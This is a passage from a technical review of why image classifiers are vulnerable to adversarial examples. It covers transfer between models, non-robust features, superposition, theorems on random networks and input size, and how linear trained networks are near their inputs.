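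To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class a high score only near a learned centre. When the maxout network misclassified an example, softmax regression predicted the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Most of this gap comes from how often each shallow classifier was wrong. Counting only examples that both the maxout network and the shallow classifier misclassified, the rates were 84.6% for softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network. Dividing the first pair of rates by the second shows that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the images that the maxout network got wrong, and the RBF network about 29%.

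The remaining gap of 30 percentage points fits the hypothesis. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is far above the 11% expected from random guessing among nine wrong digits, even though this network is supposed to be the nonlinear comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it must have a strong linear component, since it agreed with softmax regression about as often (53.6%). Another possible explanation is that some digits resemble each other. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, and any competent classifier might pick up on that. Measuring how often the classifiers agree when they misclassify ordinary distorted digits would have helped to separate these explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, not that it explains every shared error.

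The measurements in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) fit the idea of a common classifier poorly. The paper compares which parts of the input different image classifiers are adversarially sensitive to. Between classifiers without adversarial training, the similarity is near zero and attacks transfer weakly, whereas their sensitivities should overlap if they all resembled one linear classifier. The paper attacks them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the image back within the allowed distance after each one. PGD can exploit nonlinearities specific to the network it attacks, so a single FGSM step might transfer better.

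### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause of transfer in the data. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

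$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition. The brightness shift in Fawzi and colleagues' images of lines is an example, because a tiny change to every pixel reverses it. Standard training rewards a feature for predicting the label, whether or not it survives an attack, so it encourages a network to use both robust and non-robust features.

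This puts boundary tilting in a different light. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting when a classifier gives too much weight to directions in which images hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues studied two normally distributed classes centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is then

$$y = \mathrm{sign}(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$$

and $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives large weights to directions with little variance. Suppose that one input averages 1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent second input averages 0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best weights are 1 and 40. Using both inputs lowers the error rate from 16% to 1.3%, but it also brings the class centres from a distance of 1 to within 0.125 of the boundary. Here the boundary tilts because the second input is informative, and more training data would not straighten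 it.

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, in the standard way. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 assign the image to that class. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of nine animal classes. Then they relabelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

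| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, some of the test accuracy may come from a little robust evidence for the target class that the perturbation adds. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage alone gives a small amount of test accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem by giving all images of one class the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would repeat that wrong label on the test images and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, therefore means that the perturbations carry information about the target class that also holds for new images.

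The result is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial perturbations only exploit accidents of a training set, but it is less of a problem for the linear account of transfer. The weights of a good linear classifier also generalise, so a new classifier trained on images shifted along those weights could learn similar weights. Non-robust features also help explain why different networks would learn the same fragile directions.

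In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from unrelated CIFAR-10 images and adjusted each one until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to a chosen training image. A new network trained on these images in the standard way was 85.4% accurate on clean images and 21.85% accurate under attack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A network trained on the original images scored 95.25% and 0.0%. Since the new network had no adversarial training of its own, the data must account for part of the vulnerability. But making the new images required an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't offer a way to avoid adversarial training.

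To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned more from these images were also the ones whose normally trained versions misclassified more of the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. A correlation across five architectures is weak evidence, but Preetum Nakkiran found a consistent result when he constructed perturbations that don't transfer. Training on them didn't produce a good classifier. These perturbations still fooled the network he made them for, so the group acknowledged that non-robust features can't be the only source of adversarial examples.

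Transfer between adversarially trained networks is also hard to explain by common non-robust features, because adversarial training should discourage networks from using those features and so remove a source of transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* nevertheless reports consistently positive similarity and stronger transfer between adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports strong transfer between such networks and attributes it to their shared reliance on features with visible meaning, such as whole objects. So networks can share weaknesses without sharing non-robust features. The near-zero similarity between normally trained classifiers is as hard to reconcile with common non-robust features as with a common linear classifier.

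### Features that share neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause of transfer in how networks store features. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a ResNet-18 reads the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of that size. Some of the class directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions and can still recover each of them approximately. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading feature $j$ from the layer gives

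$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because a natural image activates few features at a time. But if 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of feature $j$ by 0.5. Small changes to many features add up, just as small changes to many pixels do in the dot-product argument.

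Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that interference might even be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed more of them into the hidden units and generally became easier to attack. But vulnerability dropped in a range where features paired off in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

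Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connected that arrangement to transfer. They designed an artificial task in which each class has its own group of inputs and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The correct answer is thus known exactly after any change. Their network has two linear layers. The first, $W_e$, compresses the inputs into $m$ hidden values, and the second gives each of $k$ classes a score by multiplying the hidden values by that class's weights, $w_c$. The best perturbation of a given Euclidean length for raising the score of class $t$ over class $s$ is proportional to

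$$W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

PGD found nearly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is unsurprising because the whole network is a linear classifier and the formula is the difference between two classes' effective weights. Stevinson and colleagues got more informative results by varying the number of hidden values relative to the number of classes. With as many hidden values as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. With two hidden values, accuracy under attack at a Euclidean distance of 0.2 fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. All these networks are linear, so linearity alone can't explain the difference. Stevinson and colleagues say their account refines the linearity hypothesis, in that linearity lets a gradient attack work and interference determines which directions are sensitive.

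They then varied which inputs tended to be active together. Training arranges such inputs so that they interfere less. When inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

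Two networks can arrange their features in the same way even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Rotation leaves every dot product between features unchanged, so the same change to the input works on both networks. A change made directly to the hidden values usually won't work on both, because the same feature points in a different direction in each network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on the raw inputs of image classifiers transfer, while attacks on their internal representations do not.

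The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2 to 10 values before the class scores. With 2 values, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With 10 values, the correlation fell to 0.16. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 values reduced the overlaps but raised accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255 only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Overlaps in earlier layers might still matter. The transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come only from the artificial task, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

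If superposition were the main cause in real networks, adversarial training should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in their small networks and saw signs of the same effect in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. Since nobody can list a real network's features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It reconstructed activity more accurately in the more robust networks, which they took to mean less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that they did not test other possible reasons for the better reconstruction.

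Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a small network 100 features and designated 70 of them as non-robust by making them 30 times weaker than the others. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. However, the design made this outcome likely, because features that weak contribute very little to the reconstruction error and the attack could easily overwhelm them.

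Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition in larger networks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered this number when the task was hard for the size of the network. When the network had capacity to spare, the number could rise, meaning that more features were packed into the same neurons, even as robustness improved. More superposition therefore doesn't always mean more vulnerability.

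## What can be proved about random networks and input size

Non-robust features and superposition explain adversarial examples by what a network learns, but an untrained network can have adversarial examples too. When all its weights are random, as they are before training starts, a small change to almost any input can reverse the sign of its output. Such a network has not learned any correct answers, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign. Because random weights have simple statistics, theorists can prove that the network is nearly linear around an input, which Goodfellow and colleagues could only infer from experiments.

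### Why a short step is enough

Take a network with $n$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs and a single output:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x)$$

Each entry of the weight vector $w_i$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, and each $a_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has Euclidean length √n, as it would if its values were typically about 1 in size. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) estimated the output and gradient of this network in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

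With this scaling, each $w_i\cdot x$ has a variance of 1. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves a mean square of 1/2. Because the signs $a_i$ are random, most of the sum cancels and its typical size is √(m/2). Dividing by √m gives a typical output size of about 0.7, however many inputs or hidden units there are.

The gradient is the sum of $a_i w_i/\sqrt m$ over the ReLUs that are on, which is about half of them. Each $w_i$ has length close to 1, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, adding $m/2$ of them gives a vector of length about $\sqrt{m/2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives the gradient a length of about 0.7 also.

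If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length 1 along it would change the output by about 0.7, enough to cancel a typical output. A step of length 3 would reverse the output's sign for 99.7% of random networks. An image with 784 values has length 28, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has length 388, so a step of 3 is 11% of the first and 0.8% of the second. As in the dot-product argument, such a small step would be enough because the image's contributions to the output mostly cancel, while the attacker's changes all move it in the same direction.

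The argument still needs a proof that the gradient barely changes over the step. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses a version of this condition that specifies how much change is tolerable. Suppose the output has absolute value at most $a$, the gradient at the input has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The slope is then at least $2C/3$ throughout the step, so a step of length $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to reverse its sign.

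A ReLU network's gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. A step of length 1 at right angles to the 784-value image turns the input by about 2 degrees, so a random ReLU has a 1.1% chance of switching. The units that switch change the gradient by about √0.011 ≈ 0.11, or 15% of its length. For the photograph, the change is 4% of the gradient's length.

But this estimate assumes that someone fixed the direction of the step before drawing the weights. An attacker chooses it afterwards and might find a direction in which far more units switch. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bounded the change in the gradient for every nearby point at once. They covered the neighbourhood of the input with a fine grid and showed that the chance of failure at each grid point is so small that the sum over all of them is still small. The conditions on width in their theorems come largely from this argument.

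### Theorems for fully connected networks

The first theorem of this kind was proved by Daniely and Schacham (2020) in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It shows that in ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before, the gradient stays large throughout the neighbourhood of a typical input. The gradient does not have to stay constant, because an attacker who takes many small steps and recomputes it after each one keeps making progress even if the path curves. The theorem therefore explains the success of gradient attacks by steepness and provides little evidence about linearity.

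Bubeck and colleagues proved that one straight step is enough to produce an adversarial example for networks with one hidden layer, and they regarded their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. They also noted that for ReLU networks an attacker could replace the gradient with the direction $\sum_i a_iw_i$, which doesn't depend on the input. This direction shares about half its terms with the gradient at any given input, so a step along it is about 70% as effective as a step along the gradient. We would expect a single direction to work for every input if the classifier were linear.

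Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to deeper networks and proved that such networks are very close to random linear functions around a given input. The proof relies heavily on the narrowest layer. Later layers depend on the input only through that layer's few values, so a much smaller grid is enough to cover the possibilities.

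The bound on the size of the perturbation grows exponentially with depth, and some limit on depth is provably unavoidable. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between the signals from two inputs. Signals from inputs 90 degrees apart are on average about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 degrees after two. With at least $n^3$ layers of suitable width, the network is robust only because its output is almost the same for all inputs of a given length, so no change of direction can reverse the output's sign. For MNIST's 784-pixel images, $n^3$ is about 480 million layers.

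The earlier theorems also had upper limits on width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed these limits by showing only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for a one-step attack to work. The gradient's direction is hard to analyse because it depends on the weights, but it does so only through a few projections. They held those projections fixed and treated the rest of the weights as freshly drawn.

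| Theorem | Network | Conditions on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Above about $n\log^2 n$, below about $\exp(n^{0.24})$ | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
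| Montanari and Wu | Most activation functions, two or more layers | Widths that grow with $n$, at any rate | One step |

Montanari and Wu's theorem holds even for strongly curved activation functions, so the near-linearity of random networks must come from adding up many independent units. Replacing ReLUs with more nonlinear units would therefore not be enough to remove it at the start of training. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead expected networks to be nearly linear because designers choose nearly linear units.

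The scale of the input still matters for some activation functions. Montanari and Wu give the example of a unit that outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1. If the input is much shorter than √n, every hidden unit outputs zero, and a small change to the input leaves the network's output at zero.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image, so their effective weights aren't independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids this problem with a geometric argument that doesn't involve the gradient.

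The argument is simplest for activation functions that satisfy $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Applying the same rotation to the channels at every position of the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. Since random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, a fixed input can be treated as a randomly rotated copy of itself. Reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so the output is positive for half of the rotated copies and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality implies that, in a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half of the space. The input is therefore probably close to one where the output has the opposite sign.

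Only the first layer needs random weights in this version of the theorem. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as their weights don't depend on the first layer's. Daniely proved a similar result for random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth. His argument shows that adversarial examples can exist in random networks for reasons unrelated to local linearity. But as Montanari and Wu point out about isoperimetric arguments in general, it doesn't explain why a gradient attack finds them so easily.

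Daniely and Mehalel proved that, for random convolutional networks of fixed depth, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses the output with probability at least 0.95. The length of the step relative to the input shrinks as one over the square root of the total number of input values, which is essentially the best possible rate. Daniely's guarantee depends mainly on the number of channels, so it is too weak to be useful for a photograph with three colour channels.

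The newer theorem doesn't apply to ordinary image classifiers either. It excludes ReLUs, though it allows smooth approximations to them. It also requires every layer, including the input, to have many channels, and the number of channels can't grow much from one layer to the next. ResNet-50 fails both channel requirements because its input has only three colour channels and its first layer expands them to 64. Neither theorem covers transformers.

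### Networks whose weights barely move

A very wide network can fit its training data while each hidden unit's weights stay close to their random starting values. Theorists call this lazy training, and they study it because they can prove that such networks learn and generalise. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that these networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

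Another theorem covers ReLU networks with $m$ hidden units in which no unit's weight vector has moved further than a constant divided by √m from its random starting value. With high probability, one gradient step reverses the output at a given input for all such networks at once. The step is again about 1/√n of the input's length. No training method, including adversarial training, can therefore produce a robust network unless the weights move further. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the error rate under attack is at least 90%.

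The theorem requires the network's width to be between $n^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(n^{0.24})$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For MNIST, the lower limit is about 8.8 million units, while $\exp(n^{0.24})$ is only about 140. Unless the unspecified constant is very large, no width satisfies both limits until the input has about 3 million values. The theorem therefore describes extremely large inputs, and experiments are needed to show whether its conclusion holds for ordinary images.

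Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on the 0s and 1s of MNIST, shrunk to sizes between 5 by 5 and 28 by 28 pixels. They stopped training once any unit's weights had moved too far. All the networks had test errors below 1%, and the smallest gradient step that changed a network's classification shrank as 1/√n relative to the input, as predicted. When Wang and colleagues let the weights move further, it took larger steps to fool the networks.

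They then used adversarial training with PGD, pulling the weights back whenever they moved beyond the limit. For full-size digits scaled to length 1 and attacks of length 0.2, accuracy under attack fell to zero when the limit was well below 25/√m, but the networks could become completely robust to the attack when it was slightly above 25/√m. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, that limit is 0.79, while the weight vectors start with a length of about 28. Moving the weight vectors by roughly 3% of their starting length was therefore enough for the theorem's conclusion to no longer hold, at least on this very easy task.

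The size of the starting weights can also affect robustness. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022), which studies regression with unlimited training data, reports that badly scaled starting weights can make lazily trained networks less robust, because the trained network may keep the weaknesses of the random network it started from.

### Larger images and larger gradients

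Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that in practice it doesn't. Programmers give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights so that its output keeps the same typical size. With $n$ inputs, the weights have a typical size of 1/√n. An attacker who changes every input by ε can therefore shift the unit's output by about

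$$\varepsilon \times n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \varepsilon\sqrt n$$

Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 multiplies the number of inputs by 64 and the attacker's effect by 8. Tanay and Griffin object that the unaltered image's score grows just as fast, which can be true for a trained classifier whose weights align with the images. Random weights don't align with the images, so the output stays the same size while the attacker's effect grows.

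Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for a wide range of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. A deeper or wider network has more paths from an input to the output, but the usual scaling of the starting weights exactly compensates for them. The proof assumes that the weights are independent from layer to layer and that each ReLU is off half the time, regardless of the weights. It doesn't cover networks with skip connections. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller because it gives its inputs smaller weights than the theorem assumes.

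Training breaks these assumptions, so they tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to as large as 256 by 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters for each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same. The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries grew in proportion to √n even after training, and PGD attacks became more successful. The attacks add evidence that the gradient doesn't provide, because a larger loss gradient does not necessarily mean a smaller margin.

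Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then about the same for all four image sizes, as though the networks had learned to shrink the images back to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying them.

Tanay and Griffin had found no such growth when they enlarged MNIST digits for a linear SVM. The copied pixels may explain the difference. If four neighbouring pixels are always equal, no training image varies in the directions that make them differ. A network with random starting weights responds to those directions anyway, and training does little to remove the response. Tanay and Griffin's SVM had no random starting weights, and they had added noise to the images, which penalised any weight on differences between copies.

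*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies a simpler version of this situation, in which gradient descent trains the first layer on data confined to a subspace. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies inside the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value unless a separate penalty shrinks it. Training can therefore completely change how the network behaves on the data and still leave its behavior random in directions that only an attacker would use. This analysis applies only loosely to the enlarged photographs, because convolutional filters also process the edges between blocks of copied pixels.

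Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested real high-resolution images. They collected about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as it had with copied pixels. But with adversarial training, the networks reached a better compromise between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the smaller ones. More input pixels can therefore help a network if its training forces it to use them well.

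They also found that during training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and that this difference increased with image size. They suggested that networks may tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training images.

### What training changes

In a random network the output is small because the input and the gradient are almost at right angles. Training pushes the outputs for training images away from zero, so the number of inputs no longer determines the distance to the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin's half-image classifier, for example, withstands far larger perturbations than a typical random linear classifier with the same number of inputs. Proofs about fully trained networks therefore have to start from the weights that gradient descent reaches.

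Random networks can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between models either. The gradients of two networks with independently drawn weights are almost at right angles, so a perturbation made for one affects the other about as much as random noise of the same length. When adversarial examples transfer between trained networks with different random seeds, the directions those networks share must come from the data or the training.

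Bubeck and colleagues recall that networks adversarially trained on one-step attacks can resist those attacks but still fail against attacks with several steps. If a network were nearly linear over the whole allowed distance, the extra steps would add almost nothing. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether randomly initialized networks stay nearly linear after ordinary training.

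## How linear trained networks are near their inputs

The theorems about random networks stop applying once training has moved the weights far enough, so researchers have to measure how linear a trained network is. Their results seem to conflict. One group found that a linear model predicts how close adversarial examples lie to an image, and another claimed to have falsified the assumption behind the linearity hypothesis. Much of the apparent conflict arises because "linear" can refer to three different properties.

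### Three properties with one name

The pattern of on and off ReLUs divides the space of images into pieces. The logits are linear within each piece, and their gradients change at its border, where a unit switches on or off. In the strictest kind of linearity, an image and its adversarial example lie in the same piece, so the gradient at the image exactly predicts the change in every logit.

The gradient can also stay nearly constant across many pieces. Suppose an image has a logit gap of 2, and a perturbation of length 0.2 takes it through four pieces of equal width, where the gap shrinks at rates of 10, 9, 11 and 10 per unit of distance. The gradient at the image predicts that the gap will shrink by 10 × 0.2 = 2. This is exactly what happens, even though the path crosses three borders. In general, a perturbation $\eta$ changes a logit $f$ by

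$$f(x+\eta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \eta\cdot\nabla f(x+t\eta)\,dt$$

This formula depends on the gradient only through its dot product with the perturbation $\eta$. A change in the gradient perpendicular to $\eta$, however large, does not affect the output.

A flat decision boundary is a different property. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of points where $f_i - f_j = 0$, and it is flat if these points form a hyperplane, the high-dimensional counterpart of a plane. Flatness depends only on where $f_i - f_j$ is zero, not on its values elsewhere. If $f_i - f_j = (w\cdot x+b)^3$, the boundary is the same hyperplane as it would be without the cube, but the gradient shrinks to zero as an image approaches it. The gradient at the image would then be a poor guide to the image's distance from the boundary.

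If a region is a single linear piece, the gradient is constant there, and if the gradient is constant, any boundaries in the region are flat, but neither implication holds in reverse. The dot-product argument requires only that the slope along the perturbation stay steep enough for the image to reach the boundary, which is a weaker condition than any of these three properties. Finding many linear pieces or a curved boundary is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

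### Linear only where there is an object

Goodfellow and colleagues had gathered their evidence mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues pointed out that the objects in these images are always centred and about the same size. They instead attacked the convolutional networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG on ImageNet, where an object can be anywhere in the photograph. They used FGSM and the slower search of Szegedy and colleagues, and counted an image as misclassified if the correct class was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

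They computed a perturbation for the whole photograph and then kept only part of it. Keeping only the part inside a box around the object lowered accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation did. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when they kept only the part on the background. For the slower search, this is partly because the perturbation is already concentrated on the object. But they reported the same pattern for FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount.

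A single linear classifier would apply the same weights to every photograph, wherever the object was, so there would be no reason for its sensitive pixels to move with the object. The masking test is therefore good evidence that the network is not a single linear classifier. But a network can be almost linear around each photograph and still have different weights around different ones, so the test is not evidence against local linearity.

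A linear function with no offset satisfies $f(x+\eta) = f(x) + f(\eta)$, so Luo and colleagues next fed the networks the perturbation alone and compared the resulting score with the change the perturbation caused in the photograph's score. The two were unrelated. But a perturbation alone is an image of noise, far from any photograph, and the linearity hypothesis doesn't require the same weights to apply there.

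They also tested linearity close to the photograph. They drew a straight line between the correct class's scores on the unaltered photograph and after twice the smallest successful perturbation, then measured how far the score after the smallest successful perturbation was from the line's midpoint. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than the additive rule's. This is a weak test, because the additive rule fails so badly and a symmetrical S-shaped curve would also pass. Still, it measures how the score changes along the perturbation, which is what the dot-product argument depends on.

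From these results, Luo and colleagues proposed that a network is locally linear to changes in regions that contain an object it recognises. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that it acts nonlinearly everywhere else, but in the final version they wrote only that it *may*, because they had not tested which other regions might produce linear behaviour. Their explanation for this linearity is that a recognised object turns on many ReLUs, which pass changes through linearly while they are on. When the perturbation grows, more units switch off and the score changes more slowly, as they observed in their plots.

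They then used local linearity to predict the effect of cropping an adversarial photograph around its object. If the network is linear near the photograph, the score after cropping is the sum of a term for the object and a term for the perturbation. The network has learned to recognise objects at different sizes and positions, so the object's term should survive the crop. It has not learned to respond to the perturbation in the same way, so the perturbation should lose much of its effect. Cropping restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, even when the attacker had planned for one crop and the defender used another. This fits the prediction, though the defender has the advantage of choosing the crop after the attacker has acted.

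Luo and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that all networks resemble one common linear classifier. Perturbations just large enough to be slightly visible reduced a network's accuracy to between 10% and 20% when the attack targeted that network, but only to between 40% and 60% in the worst case when it targeted one of the other networks. They suggested that networks trained on ImageNet differ from one another more than networks trained on MNIST do.

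### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to list every linear piece of a network that a straight line through input space crosses. Along such a line, the weighted sum going into each ReLU of the first layer changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point that can be found by division. Between neighbouring crossing points, the layer's output also moves in a straight line, so the same calculation works for the next layer. The method often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

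On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the line from a black image to a test image crossed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Adversarial perturbations are much shorter than these lines, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the lines from test images to misclassified FGSM examples also crossed many pieces. They had expected each image and its adversarial example to lie in the same piece if the linearity hypothesis held. The lines to FGSM examples usually crossed more pieces per unit of distance than lines in random directions.

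They concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions and that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linearity hypothesis. But the difference between the directions is modest. In one of their two sets of tests, the median FGSM line for normally trained networks had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line, and for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or lower.

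The more serious problem is that Goodfellow and colleagues never required the two images to lie in the same linear piece. The number of pieces depends heavily on the number of units and is a poor measure of how much the gradient changes, as a random network shows. For the 784-value input considered earlier, a perturbation of length 1 switches about 1.1% of the ReLUs on or off in a random network with one hidden layer. With 10,000 units, the path crosses about 110 borders, but the gradient changes by only about 15% of its length. Doubling the width doubles the number of borders crossed but leaves the relative change in the gradient the same.

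Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the hypothesis required only a reasonably constant gradient, a weaker assumption than the one they had tested. So they compared the gradient at each original image with the gradient in every piece on the way to its FGSM example, giving wider pieces more weight. The average error was above 250%, which they took as further evidence against the hypothesis because the gradient at the image poorly approximated the gradients further along.

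But this number is for the whole gradient, and only the component along the perturbation changes the output. An error of 250% can therefore leave the straight-line prediction accurate or make it fail completely, depending on the direction of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the gradient changes by 2.5 times its original length in a direction unrelated to the perturbation, the component of that change along the perturbation is typically 2.5/√3072, or 4.5% of the original length, and the prediction remains accurate. If the whole change points against the perturbation, the slope reverses and the prediction fails.

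The truth is probably somewhere in between. The ReLUs that switch are the ones whose inputs the perturbation changes most relative to their distance from zero, so the resulting changes in the gradient are unlikely to be at right angles to the perturbation. We could measure the effect of these changes by dividing the actual change in the logit gap by the change that the gradient at the image predicts. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method suits this well because it describes the network's output exactly at every point on the line.

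Their measure may have another weakness, because they describe the gradient at the original image as the one that FGSM uses, which would be the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient changes a great deal even if the logits are exactly linear. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, apart from its sign. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the probability of the wrong class starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.5 at the decision boundary. It averages about 0.15 along the way, so the average error would be almost 1,400% even with perfectly linear logits. This objection doesn't apply if they used the gradients of the logits instead.

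Their results show that trained networks are not strictly linear, and that the gradient as a whole can change a lot over a small distance. This doesn't conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that the score falls in a nearly straight line, because the score depends on only one component of the gradient.

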